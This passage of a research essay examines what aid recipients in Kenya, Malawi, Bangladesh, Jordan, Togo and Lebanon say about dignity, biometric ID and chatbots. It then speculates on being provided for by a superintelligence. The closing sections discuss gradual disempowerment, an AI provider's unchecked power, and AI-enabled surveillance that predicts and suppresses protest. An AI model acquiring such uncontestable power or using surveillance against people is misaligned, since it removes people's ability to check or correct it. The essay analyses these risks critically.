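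Pay was only part of the complaint. One community leader said that a vehicle came at noon to take the Kenyan staff to lunch and left the refugees behind: "Whether you eat or not, no one cares." Refugees in these jobs earn money and have somewhere to go each day, but the job itself is a daily reminder of their lower status.

Zainab, a 34-year-old Somali, gave up incentive work after seeing that it offered little money and no chance of promotion. She reopened her late father's tailoring business, made traditional clothes and began teaching girls to sew. She said this gave her a sense of belonging and achievement. Mohamed selected participants partly for their varied backgrounds, and her success alone doesn't show how many refugees could do the same. But her story does suggest why work helped in the Bangladeshi trial and hurt in some Kakuma offices. A job can restore the provider's role and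 still be degrading if the employer treats some workers as inferior. Respectful treatment therefore matters at work as well as in aid, but it doesn't replace the need for work.

### Having something to offer a guest

People also provide for others by feeding visitors. In Amy Frykholm's interview *Inside the refugee city* (2016), Rahul Oka, an anthropologist who began studying trade in Kakuma in 2007, recalls what a Somali refugee told him about dignity. If the man could offer a guest only boiled water, he said, "I will feel that pinch for the rest of my life". If he could serve tea with cloves and sugar, and perhaps a flax cake, he felt like a Somali man with dignity.

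Notre Dame News' *Rahul Oka advocating for refugees in Kenya* also describes refugees inviting strangers to break the Ramadan fast with them, handing out sweets when a baby is born, and sharing tea and soft drinks at an older relative's funeral. Oka contrasts the Swahili words *heshima* (dignity) and *matharau* (humiliation and neglect), and thinks these occasions protect refugees' dignity from constant harm.

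In 2014, Kakuma's food package contained flour, maize, beans, seeds such as sorghum, salt and oil. People sold some of it to buy fish, tea or sweets. Families with no money also had to sell food to buy firewood to cook the rest. Rudolf writes in *The Place Called Nowhere* that the authorities tended to see these sales as ingratitude. Oka thought small purchases let people feel "that they are not beggars".

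A household whose ration covers only its own calories has nothing to share with others. Adding a little sugar and tea could let people be hosts again, probably at a modest cost. Cash would do this more flexibly if there were enough of it. This is an inference from Oka's years of observation and some memorable remarks, not from an experiment in which some families received tea. Sharing may not always feel good, either. Patterson's *We Survive Together* describes how South Sudanese refugees in Kakuma who received money from relatives abroad felt responsible for needy people around them. That could be a heavy burden for someone with very little.

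Generosity can also help the giver. One of Kakuma's richest merchants, an Ethiopian, paid 50 shillings a day to an old local woman who came to his shop demanding rent for her land. He also paid local people's medical bills, and they protected him. He had permission to move to America but didn't want to go, asking, "Who will call me boss?"

### Dependence on aid and dependence made by law

Barbara Harrell-Bond, an anthropologist who founded a refugee research centre at Oxford, took seriously a version of the worry that aid makes people passive. In *L'esperienza dei rifugiati in quanto beneficiari d'aiuto*, she asks whether the way organisations distribute help can weaken people's ability to cope. But she blamed the organisations rather than the refugees' characters. The writer Joshua Craze recalls her insisting that refugees do not turn into children when they leave their country, and that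 they can count themselves and organise their own distributions.

Aid organisations cause some of the dependence. Rudolf found that the UN and its partners had long discouraged business in camps like Kakuma because they had planned the camps as temporary stops, but some refugees stayed for decades.

Governments often cause more of this dependence than aid does. Hussam and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 70% of refugees live in countries with legal barriers to working. In Bangladesh, formal work is illegal for the Rohingya, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for informal work outside the camps. Only 11% of the trial's participants had worked in the month before it began. In Malawi in 2023, the government arrested refugees who worked or owned businesses in the capital, Lilongwe, and forced them back to the Dzaleka camp, so it is hard to blame food aid for their dependence.

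Even permission to work isn't enough without land, customers or capital. This is why South Sudanese refugees in Uganda spoke about fields.

Recent aid cuts in Kakuma seem to have hurt business. If aid were the main cause of dependence, the cuts should have pushed people into work and business instead. In allAfrica's *Refugee Entrepreneurs in Kenya's Kakuma Camp Struggle to Survive Aid Cuts*, a trader called Mapendo says she survived on rations and used her business income for extras such as charcoal, soap and vegetables. The ration allowed her to run a business too small to feed her family. Her customers presumably lived partly on aid too.

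The Bangladeshi trial gave people a job for two months rather than the right to look for one, so it doesn't show how much that right would improve people's sense of dignity. A change in the law could show this, and Malawi's government has indicated that it may review the rules that stop refugees working outside Dzaleka. Researchers could ask people there how they judge their own worth to their families, then ask again a year or two after any reform. They would also need to follow a similar camp in a country whose law had not changed, to separate the effect of the reform from that of changing rations and prices.

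### Eating today and wondering about next month

In September 2026, people in Dzaleka received about $8 each for the month. Ndizeye Innocent, a refugee there, says in allAfrica's *As Ration Cuts Bite, Malawi's Refugees Lose Vital Lifelines* (2026) that a basic food basket of 2,100 calories a day costs about $28. The payment covered less than a third of that, and people also needed money for soap, school materials or debt repayments.

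Besides hunger, Innocent describes the harm of not knowing whether aid will continue. The World Food Programme's payments had been changing from month to month, and the agency kept warning that future assistance was uncertain, so people were "eating today while wondering whether they will eat next month".

The fear of losing aid is distinct from the size of the payment. Suppose a refugee family receives $28 a person every month but knows that an office abroad could stop the money at any time, while a retired couple receives the same amount as a pension guaranteed by law. Both households depend entirely on money from somebody else, but only the couple can promise to pay a grandchild's school fees next year, because the family can't be sure its aid will continue, even if it is never cut.

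The possibility of a cut can also harm families materially before it happens. Shopkeepers in Kakuma, like those in Kalobeyei, hold customers' aid cards as security for credit, and a card is worth only as much as the payments they expect. "Since the aid is reduced, the credit is also reduced," a shopkeeper says in allAfrica's *Cut to the Bone*. Families then lose some of their aid along with the credit they usually rely on to survive such a loss.

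Polite staff can do little about the indignity of depending on aid. In *Can humanitarian work with refugees be humane?* (2002), Harrell-Bond connects the "inhuman" treatment of refugees by many helpers with the refugees' dependence on those helpers for survival. She writes mainly about people who misuse their power, but a considerate official also has power over a family that can't risk offending anyone. The refugees who kept quiet about abuses for fear of losing their place on the list understood this. Reliable payments that no local official could cancel would give such families more security than a friendlier official would.

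Advance notice would also help people plan, although it wouldn't raise $8 to $28. Dzaleka's residents had to worry about relocation as well as rations. According to reports in August, the government was building a new settlement in the far north, and families didn't know who would have to move, when, or what would happen to their houses and shops.

### Self-reliance as a reason to cut aid

Displaced people want to provide for themselves, but aid organisations may promote self-reliance partly for other reasons. Raouf Mazou, then UNHCR's representative in Kenya, told Notre Dame News that moving from assistance to self-reliance could bring refugees the best possible outcome. But when Frykholm asked Oka why the UN wanted Kakuma to become self-sufficient, he said one motive was that donors were getting tired.

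Later events in Kakuma fit his explanation. Cash assistance there was cut completely in June and July 2025, according to Innovations for Poverty Action (2026). In August, agencies began giving households different amounts of aid based on their assessed vulnerability. Previously, everyone had received the same amount. Joljol Yahya, a refugee who has lived in Kakuma for more than a decade, attributes the new system to global budget cuts and a growing push for self-reliance in *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025).

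A fall in donations doesn't make aid recipients better able to earn a living. Researchers from the Refugee Economies Programme followed new arrivals from 2016 in Kalobeyei, the settlement next to Kakuma. The settlement's development plan included dryland farming and kitchen gardens, but Siu and colleagues found that hardly any adults living on food transfers there had earned an income. It would be premature to reduce aid to most of these households on the grounds that they were becoming self-reliant.

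The new system also made it harder for refugees to share food, which was one of the ways they had relied on each other. According to allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, households had little left to share, and people who helped a neighbour risked revealing their category. That risk gave people a reason to hide food they could once have taken pride in serving to a guest.

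Agencies can't distribute money they don't have, and a cheap policy can still be a good one. Earning a decent living is probably better for a refugee's dignity and for the aid budget. The serious objection is to cutting aid before refugees have the permission to work, the land or the loan they need to earn more. Aid can shrink as their earnings grow, but if the cut comes first, "self-reliance" is only a euphemism for having less. The term can also imply that people who will never support themselves, such as many disabled or very old people, have failed.

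Mohamed argues that refugees want belonging, purpose and a place in their community as well as an income, so he would find even a well-ordered policy too narrow. Zainab's shop gave her these things, but a better-paid version of her old job might not have.

### What recipients ask for

When asked what help they want, Rohingya refugees say "help us go back home and give us work", according to PIDE's *The Psychosocial Value Of Employment*, a summary of a talk by Hussam. Refugees in the camps also asked her team for *haather kaaj*, something to keep their hands busy. Syrians wanted to practise their professions and have the same rights as Lebanese citizens. Refugee staff in Kakuma wanted the same pay and conditions as their Kenyan colleagues.

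People also asked for aid to continue. Earlier in 2026, the World Food Programme offered Dzaleka a choice between small payments for everyone and help for only disabled people, orphans and older refugees. Leaders of all the camp's communities refused the second option. They said that widows, teenage mothers and unemployed young people were struggling as well, and that choosing among them would divide the camp. The leaders may not have spoken for disabled people who would have received more under that plan. But their answer shows that people can want both work and a dependable payment, especially when the law keeps them from working.

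Most of these requests are for governments to meet, since a charity can't issue work permits or grant citizenship. But charities can give aid that lets people do more for themselves. Zainab's father started his shop with loaned equipment and some money for fabric and thread. In Jamtoli, one of the Rohingya camps, an international organisation set up a community kitchen with gas cookers and a stock of spices, then gave a nearby family the key and control of the rota. The organisation comes back only when a cooker breaks or the spices run out.

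## What do recipients say about aid run by machines?

Aid organisations now use scanners to check who people are, formulas to decide who qualifies, and text messages and chatbots to tell people the result or answer their questions. Staff used to do these jobs in person. In some programmes a person can apply for aid and be paid or refused without speaking to anyone.

### Good and bad news by text message

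In Lebanon, UNHCR used text messages to tell Syrians that their aid was starting or stopping. Some told Mosel and Holloway's team that simply getting the message felt undignified, particularly because they thought the agency could not understand their situation without seeing it. A woman in Beirut told Grandi and colleagues that the messages were not reaching everyone.

But other Syrians in Lebanon liked getting texts. In 15 interviews for Ground Truth Solutions' *User journeys of Syrian refugees receiving multi-purpose cash from WFP in Lebanon* (2021), people who received cash from the World Food Programme were consistently positive about the monthly text telling them that money was on their card.

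These findings are easy to reconcile, because all 15 had been chosen for aid and the text meant they could buy food. People don't need to reply to news that money has arrived, but someone whose aid has just ended wants to know why, and whether it is a mistake. The Syrians who felt slighted may have minded the news itself, or having nobody to question, more than how it was delivered. Neither study compared them with families who heard the same news from a person.

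Even the messages that recipients welcomed caused anxiety. One recipient recognised the monthly text by its shape and the sender's number, sometimes asked a neighbour to read it, and panicked when it didn't come. Another man travelled to a different town for identity checks for three months because a text had told him to. When friends said he could do them in Bar Elias, where he lived, he switched, but still wondered whether he was breaking a rule.

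Some aid workers also disliked the texts. One called them "one-directional" and said centralised assessments remove "the human aspect and, thus, dignity". Some recipients would agree, but others were glad to deal with fewer people. A young man in Tripoli preferred an electronic card because it spared him "the humiliation of waiting in line for a small box of rice".

### Iris scans in Jordan

Biometrics are bodily measurements, such as fingerprints or iris patterns, that identify a person. UNHCR (2022) tells refugees in Jordan that it uses them in 79 country operations to confirm identities and prevent fraud. In Jordan it scans the irises of everyone over five with healthy eyes, and software turns each image into a code. To withdraw cash or pay in a shop, the refugee later looks into a scanner, and the transaction goes through if the new scan matches the stored code.

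For *Digital identity, biometrics and inclusion in humanitarian responses to refugee crises* (2021), Holloway, Al Masri and Abu Yahia interviewed 45 refugees in Jordan by phone. Twenty-nine would rather have used a bank card, 10 preferred the iris scan, and six gave no preference because they felt they had no choice. Those who preferred the scan either did not understand the card or were afraid of losing it, forgetting the PIN or having the machine keep it. In a 2016 UN article, a woman in Zaatari similarly said she no longer had to worry about leaving her card at home.

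The complaints were mostly practical. Eye scanners failed in direct sunlight or when the internet was weak, and they had trouble reading older people's eyes. One man said a volunteer sometimes held his head in position until the scan worked. In an October 2020 survey, half of recipients needed four to seven attempts on average. A woman whose husband was often ill after heart surgery could not collect the money for him because the machine required a scan of his eye.

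All this also meant that people had to queue again, which electronic payment was supposed to prevent. One refugee said his wife waited two to three hours for her turn. Another said that people in line let anyone with a card go first because using a card was so quick.

Shoppers in Azraq, another Jordanian camp, pay for groceries by iris scan. According to Context's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?*, many recognised the convenience but few said they liked it. One woman found it "really tiring" because the scan took two or three tries.

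In 2016, UNHCR found that 95.5% of cash recipients were satisfied with how they got their money. People can be satisfied with one method and still prefer another, but some may have been afraid to criticise the method they used. One person Holloway and colleagues interviewed expected UNHCR to "disconnect" the scan if anyone reported a problem, and would rather wait two hours than risk losing the aid.

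Holloway and colleagues found most of their interviewees through a Facebook group for people who received aid by iris scan, and people with grievances may have been more likely to volunteer. The study can't show what share of refugees in Jordan would prefer a card to an iris scan, but the reasons people gave are specific enough for UNHCR to act on.

### Who might see the data

The refugees in Jordan saw the biometric scan as a means of getting aid, and most had not asked what it was for. One explained, "I am in need of every penny, so I didn't ask". They did not talk about it the way critics of biometrics do. Critics tend to object to surveillance and the lack of real consent, and some argue that reducing a unique person to numbers is dehumanising.

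The critics could still be right, because recipients know best how a scan feels but can't object to a use of their data that nobody has told them about. None of the 45 had received any explanation except that scanning was standard procedure, and none knew that UNHCR's official policy allowed them to register without it.

Refugees who feared a particular government had more reason to worry. Azzam, a Syrian who had been jailed and tortured after joining a protest, told Middle East Eye that he knew the regime wanted him but had registered with UNHCR to get food. Holloway and colleagues also cite research in Kakuma from a time when Kenya was trying to send Somalis home. Somali refugees there feared that police would use biometrics to control their movements.

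In Bangladesh, some Rohingya thought the iris scanner was checking for eye disease. Human Rights Watch later interviewed 24 Rohingya about their registration, and all but one said they had been told they had to register to receive aid. The other man had been asked whether his data could go to Myanmar, but didn't think he could refuse "and still get the card". According to Human Rights Watch, Bangladesh gave Myanmar data on 830,000 refugees, so critics were right to worry about where the data would go, however the refugees felt about being scanned.

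### Selection by phone records in Togo

Togo's government and GiveDirectly used phone records to choose whom to help during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their programme, Novissi, paid rural women $15.50 a month and men $13 for five months, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. People applied on a basic mobile phone. Software then estimated how poor they were from their phone use, such as how often they made calls. Those who qualified got the money at once, and the rest got a text saying they were not eligible at this time.

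Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, asked 32 people in three Togolese villages what they would not want others to know. They most often named their finances, which they wanted to hide from people nearby. They feared shame if neighbours learned they were poor, and jealousy or even witchcraft if they seemed to be doing well. They also feared that a husband or wife might take the money.

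Abide, a 38-year-old woman, had once been unable to feed her family for three days and had told only her brother-in-law. She said she would not be ashamed if the government knew, "because they are not here so they won't talk about you". A man called Soumbalo similarly said he would not mind if the government saw his mobile payments, because "they can't envy me".

For people like Abide, a distant assessor has an advantage over a village leader who knows everyone. The woman in Beirut wanted almost the opposite when she suggested that staff question her landlord and neighbours. The Rohingya had a different reason for concern, since their data could reach the government they had fled. Whether recipients find distance reassuring seems to depend on who could use their information to harm them.

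Some Togolese did fear those in power. A 60-year-old man said that anyone with a phone "has nowhere to hide". Others may have kept such worries to themselves in the hope of getting money, because many participants at first thought the researchers were from Novissi.

Kahn and colleagues also read descriptions of four imaginary uses of phone records to 13 of the villagers. All 13 approved of using the records to give money to the poorest and rejected using them to force poor people to work. Their only concern about the cash programme was accuracy, and ten of them pointed out ways the records could mislead. Soka, a 40-year-old woman, said someone can have money in a mobile account that belongs to somebody else.

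These interviews are little help in understanding how people feel when they are denied aid based on a formula. Thirteen of the 32 people interviewed had applied to Novissi and received nothing, but the interviewers asked about privacy and generally didn't mention the programme.

### Preferring a chatbot to a person

Solidarités International, an NGO that works with displaced Syrians in Lebanon, had a telephone hotline that was often busy, and callers felt that nobody listened or acted. In 2020 the NGO began developing the SOLIS Bot, a WhatsApp chatbot that let people ask questions, request help or complain.

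According to *SOLIS Bot* (2023), a case study by GSMA, the mobile industry body that funded the project, 84% of those who used the bot to get information and 81% of those who used it to request help found it more convenient than earlier channels. Among early users, 19% found it less convenient because they could not read or write well enough, so Solidarités added voice messages. Some users still did not trust the bot to get them help as effectively as a phone call or conversation would.

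One woman found it "empowering" that she no longer had to ask the *shawish*, the supervisor of her informal settlement, to make requests for her. People in Chad who said that nobody helps you without a *boulama* might appreciate the same thing. A man used the bot to report that his drinking water had not arrived. It was useful to him because a person acted on his message. Someone from Solidarités phoned the next day to say the water would come the day after.

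Pierluigi, de France and Weiss, in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* (2026), report that a significant proportion of SOLIS users preferred the bot to staff on certain topics, but they don't give the figure or name the topics. They interpret the preference as a sign of trust in Solidarités, but a busy hotline and the cost of phone credit could explain it just as well.

Privacy could be another reason, since Abide told foreign researchers something she had hidden from most of her family. People might also like that a machine never loses its temper. The article mentions this as an advantage of AI but doesn't quote any recipient saying so. There is a little more evidence that some recipients want impartial checks. A researcher told Holloway and colleagues that refugees in Uganda welcomed biometric verification because they knew others were exaggerating their family size. The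 refugees hoped less fraud would mean more aid for everyone else, but agencies have instead used such checks to reduce the total amount of aid.

Surveys of chatbot users leave out people who can't use a chatbot. *Chatbots in humanitarian contexts* (2023) warns that feedback collected digitally reflects only a small part of people's needs. In the Rohingya camps, complaint boxes and hotlines failed because fewer than 30% of refugees could read and refugees could not legally get SIM cards. They preferred to talk to someone in person or leave a message on a voice recorder.

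Almost nothing is known about what recipients think of generative AI, which composes its own answers. People wrote and checked the SOLIS Bot's messages, and Solidarités chose not to use generative AI to talk to refugees. Pierluigi and colleagues ask how communities feel about dealing with an algorithm instead of a person, but they cite no survey that answers the question.

Vinck and Pham (2026) report in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that language models are reasonably good at identifying needs that people state directly, such as hunger, but worse when fear, stigma or culture shapes what people say. A model might therefore miss a need that someone only hints at out of shame. But that person might also speak more plainly to a machine because it can't gossip, and models are improving quickly.

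### Which complaints better technology would fix

Errors are the easiest problem to reduce. A camera that works in sunlight or an ordinary bank card would satisfy many of the refugees in Jordan, and better data would make selection by formula more accurate. But no formula can determine from a phone account alone that the money in it belongs to a cousin, so people need a way to add facts that the records lack.

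A chatbot could also give thousands of families the reasons for a decision, at any hour and in their own dialect, but only if the organisation were willing to share them. Agencies in Lebanon were reluctant to share their criteria with refugees because they feared fraud and found the criteria hard to explain. A more fluent chatbot might help explain the criteria, but the agencies would still fear fraud.

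Appeals depend even more on the organisation, because somebody must have the authority to change the result. When refugees in Jordan reported failed payments to the bank, the bank told them the problem was UNHCR's. A member of the group of agencies that distributes the cash blamed refugees for coming on the wrong dates. Vinck and Pham argue that no AI system should determine who gets aid unless people can appeal and a human has clear authority to overrule it. The refugees' experience supports letting people appeal, though they did not say that a human had to decide the appeal. They would also need to be sure that they would not lose their aid for complaining.

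The absence of a person is harder to assess because recipients disagree about it and it is often unclear what they miss. In GSMA's *In conversation with Solidarités International*, an employee explains that Solidarités uses its bot for routine questions so that staff have more time for refugees with the most pressing needs. This seems sensible for someone asking when the water truck will come. But the Syrians who said that UNHCR could not understand them without seeing them were talking about whether their families would get aid. They may have wanted someone to witness how they lived, or they may have thought a visit was the only way to get the decision right. A father with an injured back might accept a machine's decision if it took his injury into account, or he might still want somebody to come and see him.

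## Which of these lessons carry over to provision by a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose one exists, means well, and supplies most of what people need, including food, homes and medicine. It also makes many of the decisions about how to supply them. Hardly anyone earns a living, because machines do almost every job better. Aid recipients have experienced parts of such a world, since they get their necessities from a far more powerful provider and often can't work.

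*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a future in which people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, so that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a more worrying one, in which people live comfortably on government payments or returns on capital but gradually lose influence over the economy and the state. In a harsher version, AI systems use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people do and outbid them, so many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. Scarcity would then return, and nearly everything aid recipients complain about could return with it. It is less obvious which of these complaints would remain if the provider were generous.

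Kulveit and colleagues argue partly from the history of states that depend on oil revenue, and the philosophers who debate friendly superintelligence argue mostly from political theory. Aid recipients offer a different kind of evidence, but applying it to a superintelligence is speculative. Their complaints have different causes, so it is easier to consider them one at a time.

### Five causes of indignity

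The last column is a forecast for a generous superintelligence.

| Cause | What recipients complain about | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Day-long queues, unexplained selection, small rations | Mostly disappears |
| Conduct of staff | Shouting, bribes, condescension, disbelief | Mostly disappears, along with some human kindness |
| Exposure before others | Neighbours watching, men and women in one line, fundraising photographs | Shrinks among people but may grow before the provider |
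| The provider's unchecked power | Fear of complaining, having no say, aid that could stop | Remains, and could get worse |
| Loss of one's own role | Not providing for a family, unused skills | Remains, and spreads to everyone |

Many complaints have several causes. The beatings in Rohingya aid queues, for instance, happened because aid was scarce, guards were violent, and refugees had no safe way to report the violence. Plentiful aid would probably prevent most such beatings, but it would not give recipients any power over the guards.

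### What plenty would fix

Abundance would end most queues and most selection of recipients. An organisation that can give enough to both the family in the tent and the family in the flat doesn't have to choose between them, ask what they ate yesterday, or explain a cut-off. Home delivery would also become easy.

People jostled in Perth's food queues even though the city had food to spare, so having plenty overall is not quite enough. A superintelligence would have to make supplies reliable at the point where people receive them, a logistical problem it should be good at solving.

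A superintelligence would also be less likely to provide things that offend recipients. Mosel and Holloway report that temporary shelters in Marawi gave women no privacy from men outside their families. In the Bangladeshi camps, organisations built the first latrines in a hurry, without separate facilities for men and women. A superintelligence that could design latrines almost instantly would not have to neglect *purdah* (the seclusion of women) to save time.

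Hardly anybody would resent a neighbour's extra lantern if they could get one themselves by asking. But some things stay scarce however productive the machines are. Only so many homes can overlook a lake, and only one family can farm a particular field. Someone still has to decide who gets them, or choose a rule for deciding, so the resentment over selection could return. It should be milder, because missing out on a lake view is much less serious than missing out on a month's food.

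### Unlimited patience

Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems can readily supply limitless patience and understanding, which most people can't get from other people. A machine doesn't have to get tired of questions, and it has no use for a bribe. It would also have less reason to doubt people, because few will lie to get something that is free to everyone.

Recipients also want to feel valued, not just to be spared insults. In IDinsight's *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community*, recipients in Kiryandongo said that GiveDirectly's community meetings and home visits made them feel valued and listened to. The visits also had a practical use, because some people were worried about what they would owe in return for the money. A machine could reassure them about that just as well. But it may not be able to make them feel valued in the way a human visitor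 does, because the visitor gives up time that could have been spent elsewhere, while a system that can hold a million conversations at once gives up nothing by holding one more.

The evidence that aid recipients prefer to deal with a person is weaker than it looks, because they were comparing people with machines much cruder than a superintelligence. After the 2015 earthquakes in Nepal, according to research cited by Mosel and Holloway, local people wanted to hear face to face about matters that affected their own needs, while aid organisations favoured the radio, which can't answer questions. In Somalia, Oxfam offered a free telephone line for feedback, and people used it a good deal.

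IDinsight's *Dignity and cash in a refugee settlement in Uganda* describes three routes to respect, which are agency, reduced inequality and representation. A superintelligence could offer agency by giving people choices, and could reduce inequality by treating them as its equals in moral worth, though not in intelligence. Representation would be harder, because a machine could not be the fellow Syrian whom the man in Arsal wanted, though it could arrange for one to visit him. In a world without jobs, plenty of people would have time for such visits, and recipients would not need to get all their recognition from the provider.

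### Fewer onlookers and one very well-informed provider

If everybody receives the same kind of support, receiving it reveals nothing embarrassing. Marawi's proud traders could probably accept a delivery that came to every house. A superintelligence would also have no donors, so it would have no reason to film sick children to arouse pity.

People can also feel exposed to the provider. Some Kenyans told GiveDirectly that they would not have felt free to ask it for underwear or a blanket. A superintelligence could work out what they needed without their having to ask, but it would still know that they needed these things. Some people, like Abide in Togo, would probably not mind a distant provider knowing.

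The Rohingya had good reason to feel differently, since Bangladesh passed their data to the government they had fled. It matters who else could get the information and what the provider could do with it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance far more extensive and accurate, and to help governments predict and suppress unrest. A provider that knows which families are about to protest could use that knowledge to fix their problem or to stop the protest.

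### Power that nobody can check

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that good intentions would not solve this problem. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A dog whose owner lets it run around the house is still subject to the owner's whims.

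On this view, a superintelligence would dominate people even if it always treated them well, because only its own wishes would restrain it. Asking people what they want would not be enough either. Sparrow thinks that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any challenge. He expects people to pander to it as pets do to their owners, and to struggle to plan while worrying about how it will respond. Aid recipients already behave somewhat like this, such as the people in Venezuela who sent blessings instead of complaints.

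Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the power would stay benevolent. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so even harsh governments have had a reason to educate people and keep them fairly content. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can use the money to keep powerful groups loyal. A government that lived on the profits of AI would be in the same position. If it also paid most people's living costs, it would have economic leverage over citizens who no longer had any over it.

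Aid organisations resemble rentier states in this respect, because their money comes from donors rather than recipients. The Listening Project's account of how these organisations come to ignore recipients is probably the most useful lesson from aid for thinking about superintelligence. A superintelligence that cared about people would not need an incentive to listen to them. But the people or companies that controlled it might need one, and recipients would have no donor to complain to, as aid recipients do now.

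Automation would also remove a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials apply rules with some discretion and that soldiers can refuse orders. A clerk can use that discretion to demand a bribe, but also to quietly put a widow back on the aid list. A fully automated provider would remove both possibilities.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that being dominated might not be so bad. If Sparrow is right, Luck argues, people should also hope that there is no God, since God could interfere in their choices and they could not remove him from power. Yet many people hope that God exists. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its life of luxury. A superintelligence that could stop this seems better than one that could not. Parents also have unchecked power over their children,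 and abolishing it would make childcare worse. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for interference that is right.

The example of the aliens shows that a superintelligence should perhaps be able to prevent an atrocity, but Luck's argument needs more than that. A superintelligence could prevent an atrocity without being able to cut off one family's food. People could accept its power to prevent atrocities and still try to stop it from controlling their means of living, for instance by giving people homes and savings that it has no authority to take. Whether any rule could bind a superintelligence is a separate problem, and Sparrow doubts that one could.

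Recipients also reject the comparison with parents. IDinsight quotes a displaced Colombian as saying, "They should not treat us as if we were children," and adding that nobody should make decisions without consulting them. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued against "guardianship", or rule by those who know best, because no group of people has the necessary knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have the knowledge to govern well, but this would answer only half of the objection, because the superintelligence would still dominate people in Pettit's sense if they had no effective way to contest what it did.

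People might not feel dominated, though. If a superintelligence delivered everything on time for fifty years, most people would probably stop thinking about its power to cut them off. They could then feel that they were treated with dignity while Sparrow's objection remained as strong as ever, and survey questions about respect would not detect the problem. People might also judge a machine generously if it had rescued them from poverty, as many Rohingya refugees judged the aid response.

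### Work that nobody needs

In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) says Bostrom distinguishes two problems about purpose. One is "shallow redundancy", in which machines have taken over paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a culture of leisure, with education that prepares them for art, sport, nature and conversation instead of jobs.

In "deep redundancy", almost any effort is pointless because AI could achieve the same result better. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and a machine could put a new language into their brains without any study. Bostrom is still fairly optimistic about such lives, which he thinks could be full of pleasure and beauty. AI could set people absorbing challenges ("artificial purpose"), and people could find meaning in loving what is good even if they no longer produced it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never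 explains how to weigh those pleasures against the meaning people would lose.

The trial of work against cash in the Rohingya camps showed that even shallow redundancy is a serious matter to many aid recipients. It also gives some support to the idea that artificial purpose can help, because researchers had devised the job that helped people. But the workers could reasonably think that somebody needed their records. The trial doesn't show whether the job would have helped if they had known that a camera could do it perfectly.

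Some roles would survive better than others. The Somali refugee who wanted to offer a guest tea with cloves still could, and a guest with unlimited tea at home could still enjoy it, just as rich people enjoy dinner at each other's houses. The role of rescuer would be harder to keep. Mosel and Holloway report that helping relatives is a matter of honour around Marawi, which is one reason most displaced families stayed in relatives' homes. If a superintelligence had housed all of them within a day, their relatives would have lost the chance to help. Most families would no doubt have preferred a home of their own, but a provider that cared about dignity might deliberately leave people some things to do for each other.

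### Is a refugee camp a good comparison?

There is a strong argument that being supported by a superintelligence would not be degrading. Much of the shame of receiving aid comes from comparison. The refugee teachers in Kakuma, for instance, worked beside better-paid Kenyans. If a superintelligence supported everyone, there would be no self-supporting neighbours to look down on anybody, and being unable to earn a living would not be a personal failure. Later generations would not remember being self-reliant. Pensioners and people with inherited wealth already live on money they are not working for, and few of them seem to feel degraded by it. Refugees have also lost homes, relatives and legal rights, so their distress is a poor guide to how people living in comfort would feel.

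The best reply is that a job did people in the Rohingya camps a lot of good even though few of their neighbours had one, so comparison with neighbours can't be the whole explanation. The refugees could remember working in Myanmar, but memory may not be the whole explanation either. In Mosel and Holloway's account, young South Sudanese refugees said their dignity suffered because they had little chance of an education and so no prospects, a complaint more about their future than their past. Pensioners and heirs also differ from most aid recipients in having a legal claim to their money, and pensioners have usually worked for decades.

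This reply is not conclusive, because young people in a camp know that others elsewhere have careers, and nobody has grown up in a world where no one has one. Still, it seems reasonable to expect the shame of being poorer than one's neighbours to fade, but much riskier to assume that people would stop wanting to be useful.

Permanence could make dependence better or worse. Many refugees hope to go home, and people who depended on a superintelligence for the rest of their lives would have no such hope. But they would be spared the monthly uncertainty if they could trust the arrangement to last. They also couldn't avoid a provider that supplied the whole world, which makes the evidence about fear of the provider more relevant to a superintelligence.

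The provider might also know what people want better than they do. This would be an improvement, since aid organisations mostly offend through ignorance. But people dislike being overruled even by those who mean well. Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* describes an experiment in which people chose between paternalistic and freer versions of six policies. On average they picked the paternalistic version 28% of the time for themselves, 38% for another employee and 65% for a child. They also believed they were more capable than the average employee. They can't all be right, but a superintelligence would be correct to think it was more capable than all of them. It could have a better argument for paternalism than any charity has had, and people might still resent the paternalism just as much.

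In Shapiro's trial, getting aid they valued more did not make people feel more autonomous, so better guesses about what people want may not either. A superintelligence that always guessed right would repeat that result on a larger scale unless it also let people decide.

### A right or a gift

Kassirer and colleagues think Americans felt less shame about money from the government than from a charity because they had paid taxes, and a pilot study fits this explanation. People rated their relationship with a government that was helping them as more like a market exchange than their relationship with a charity (4.01 versus 3.21 on a seven-point scale) and less like communal sharing (2.44 versus 3.58).

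If that explanation is right, even government money could start to feel like charity in a world where people no longer work or pay taxes, because they would have given nothing in exchange. But if people are less ashamed of government help because they consider themselves entitled to it, a law entitling everyone to support would be enough to prevent that shame. A 26-year-old Syrian woman in the Bekaa Valley told Mosel and Holloway's team that dignity "is all about rights". Her remark is some evidence for the second explanation, though Syrians there were thinking of residency, work and health care as well as aid.

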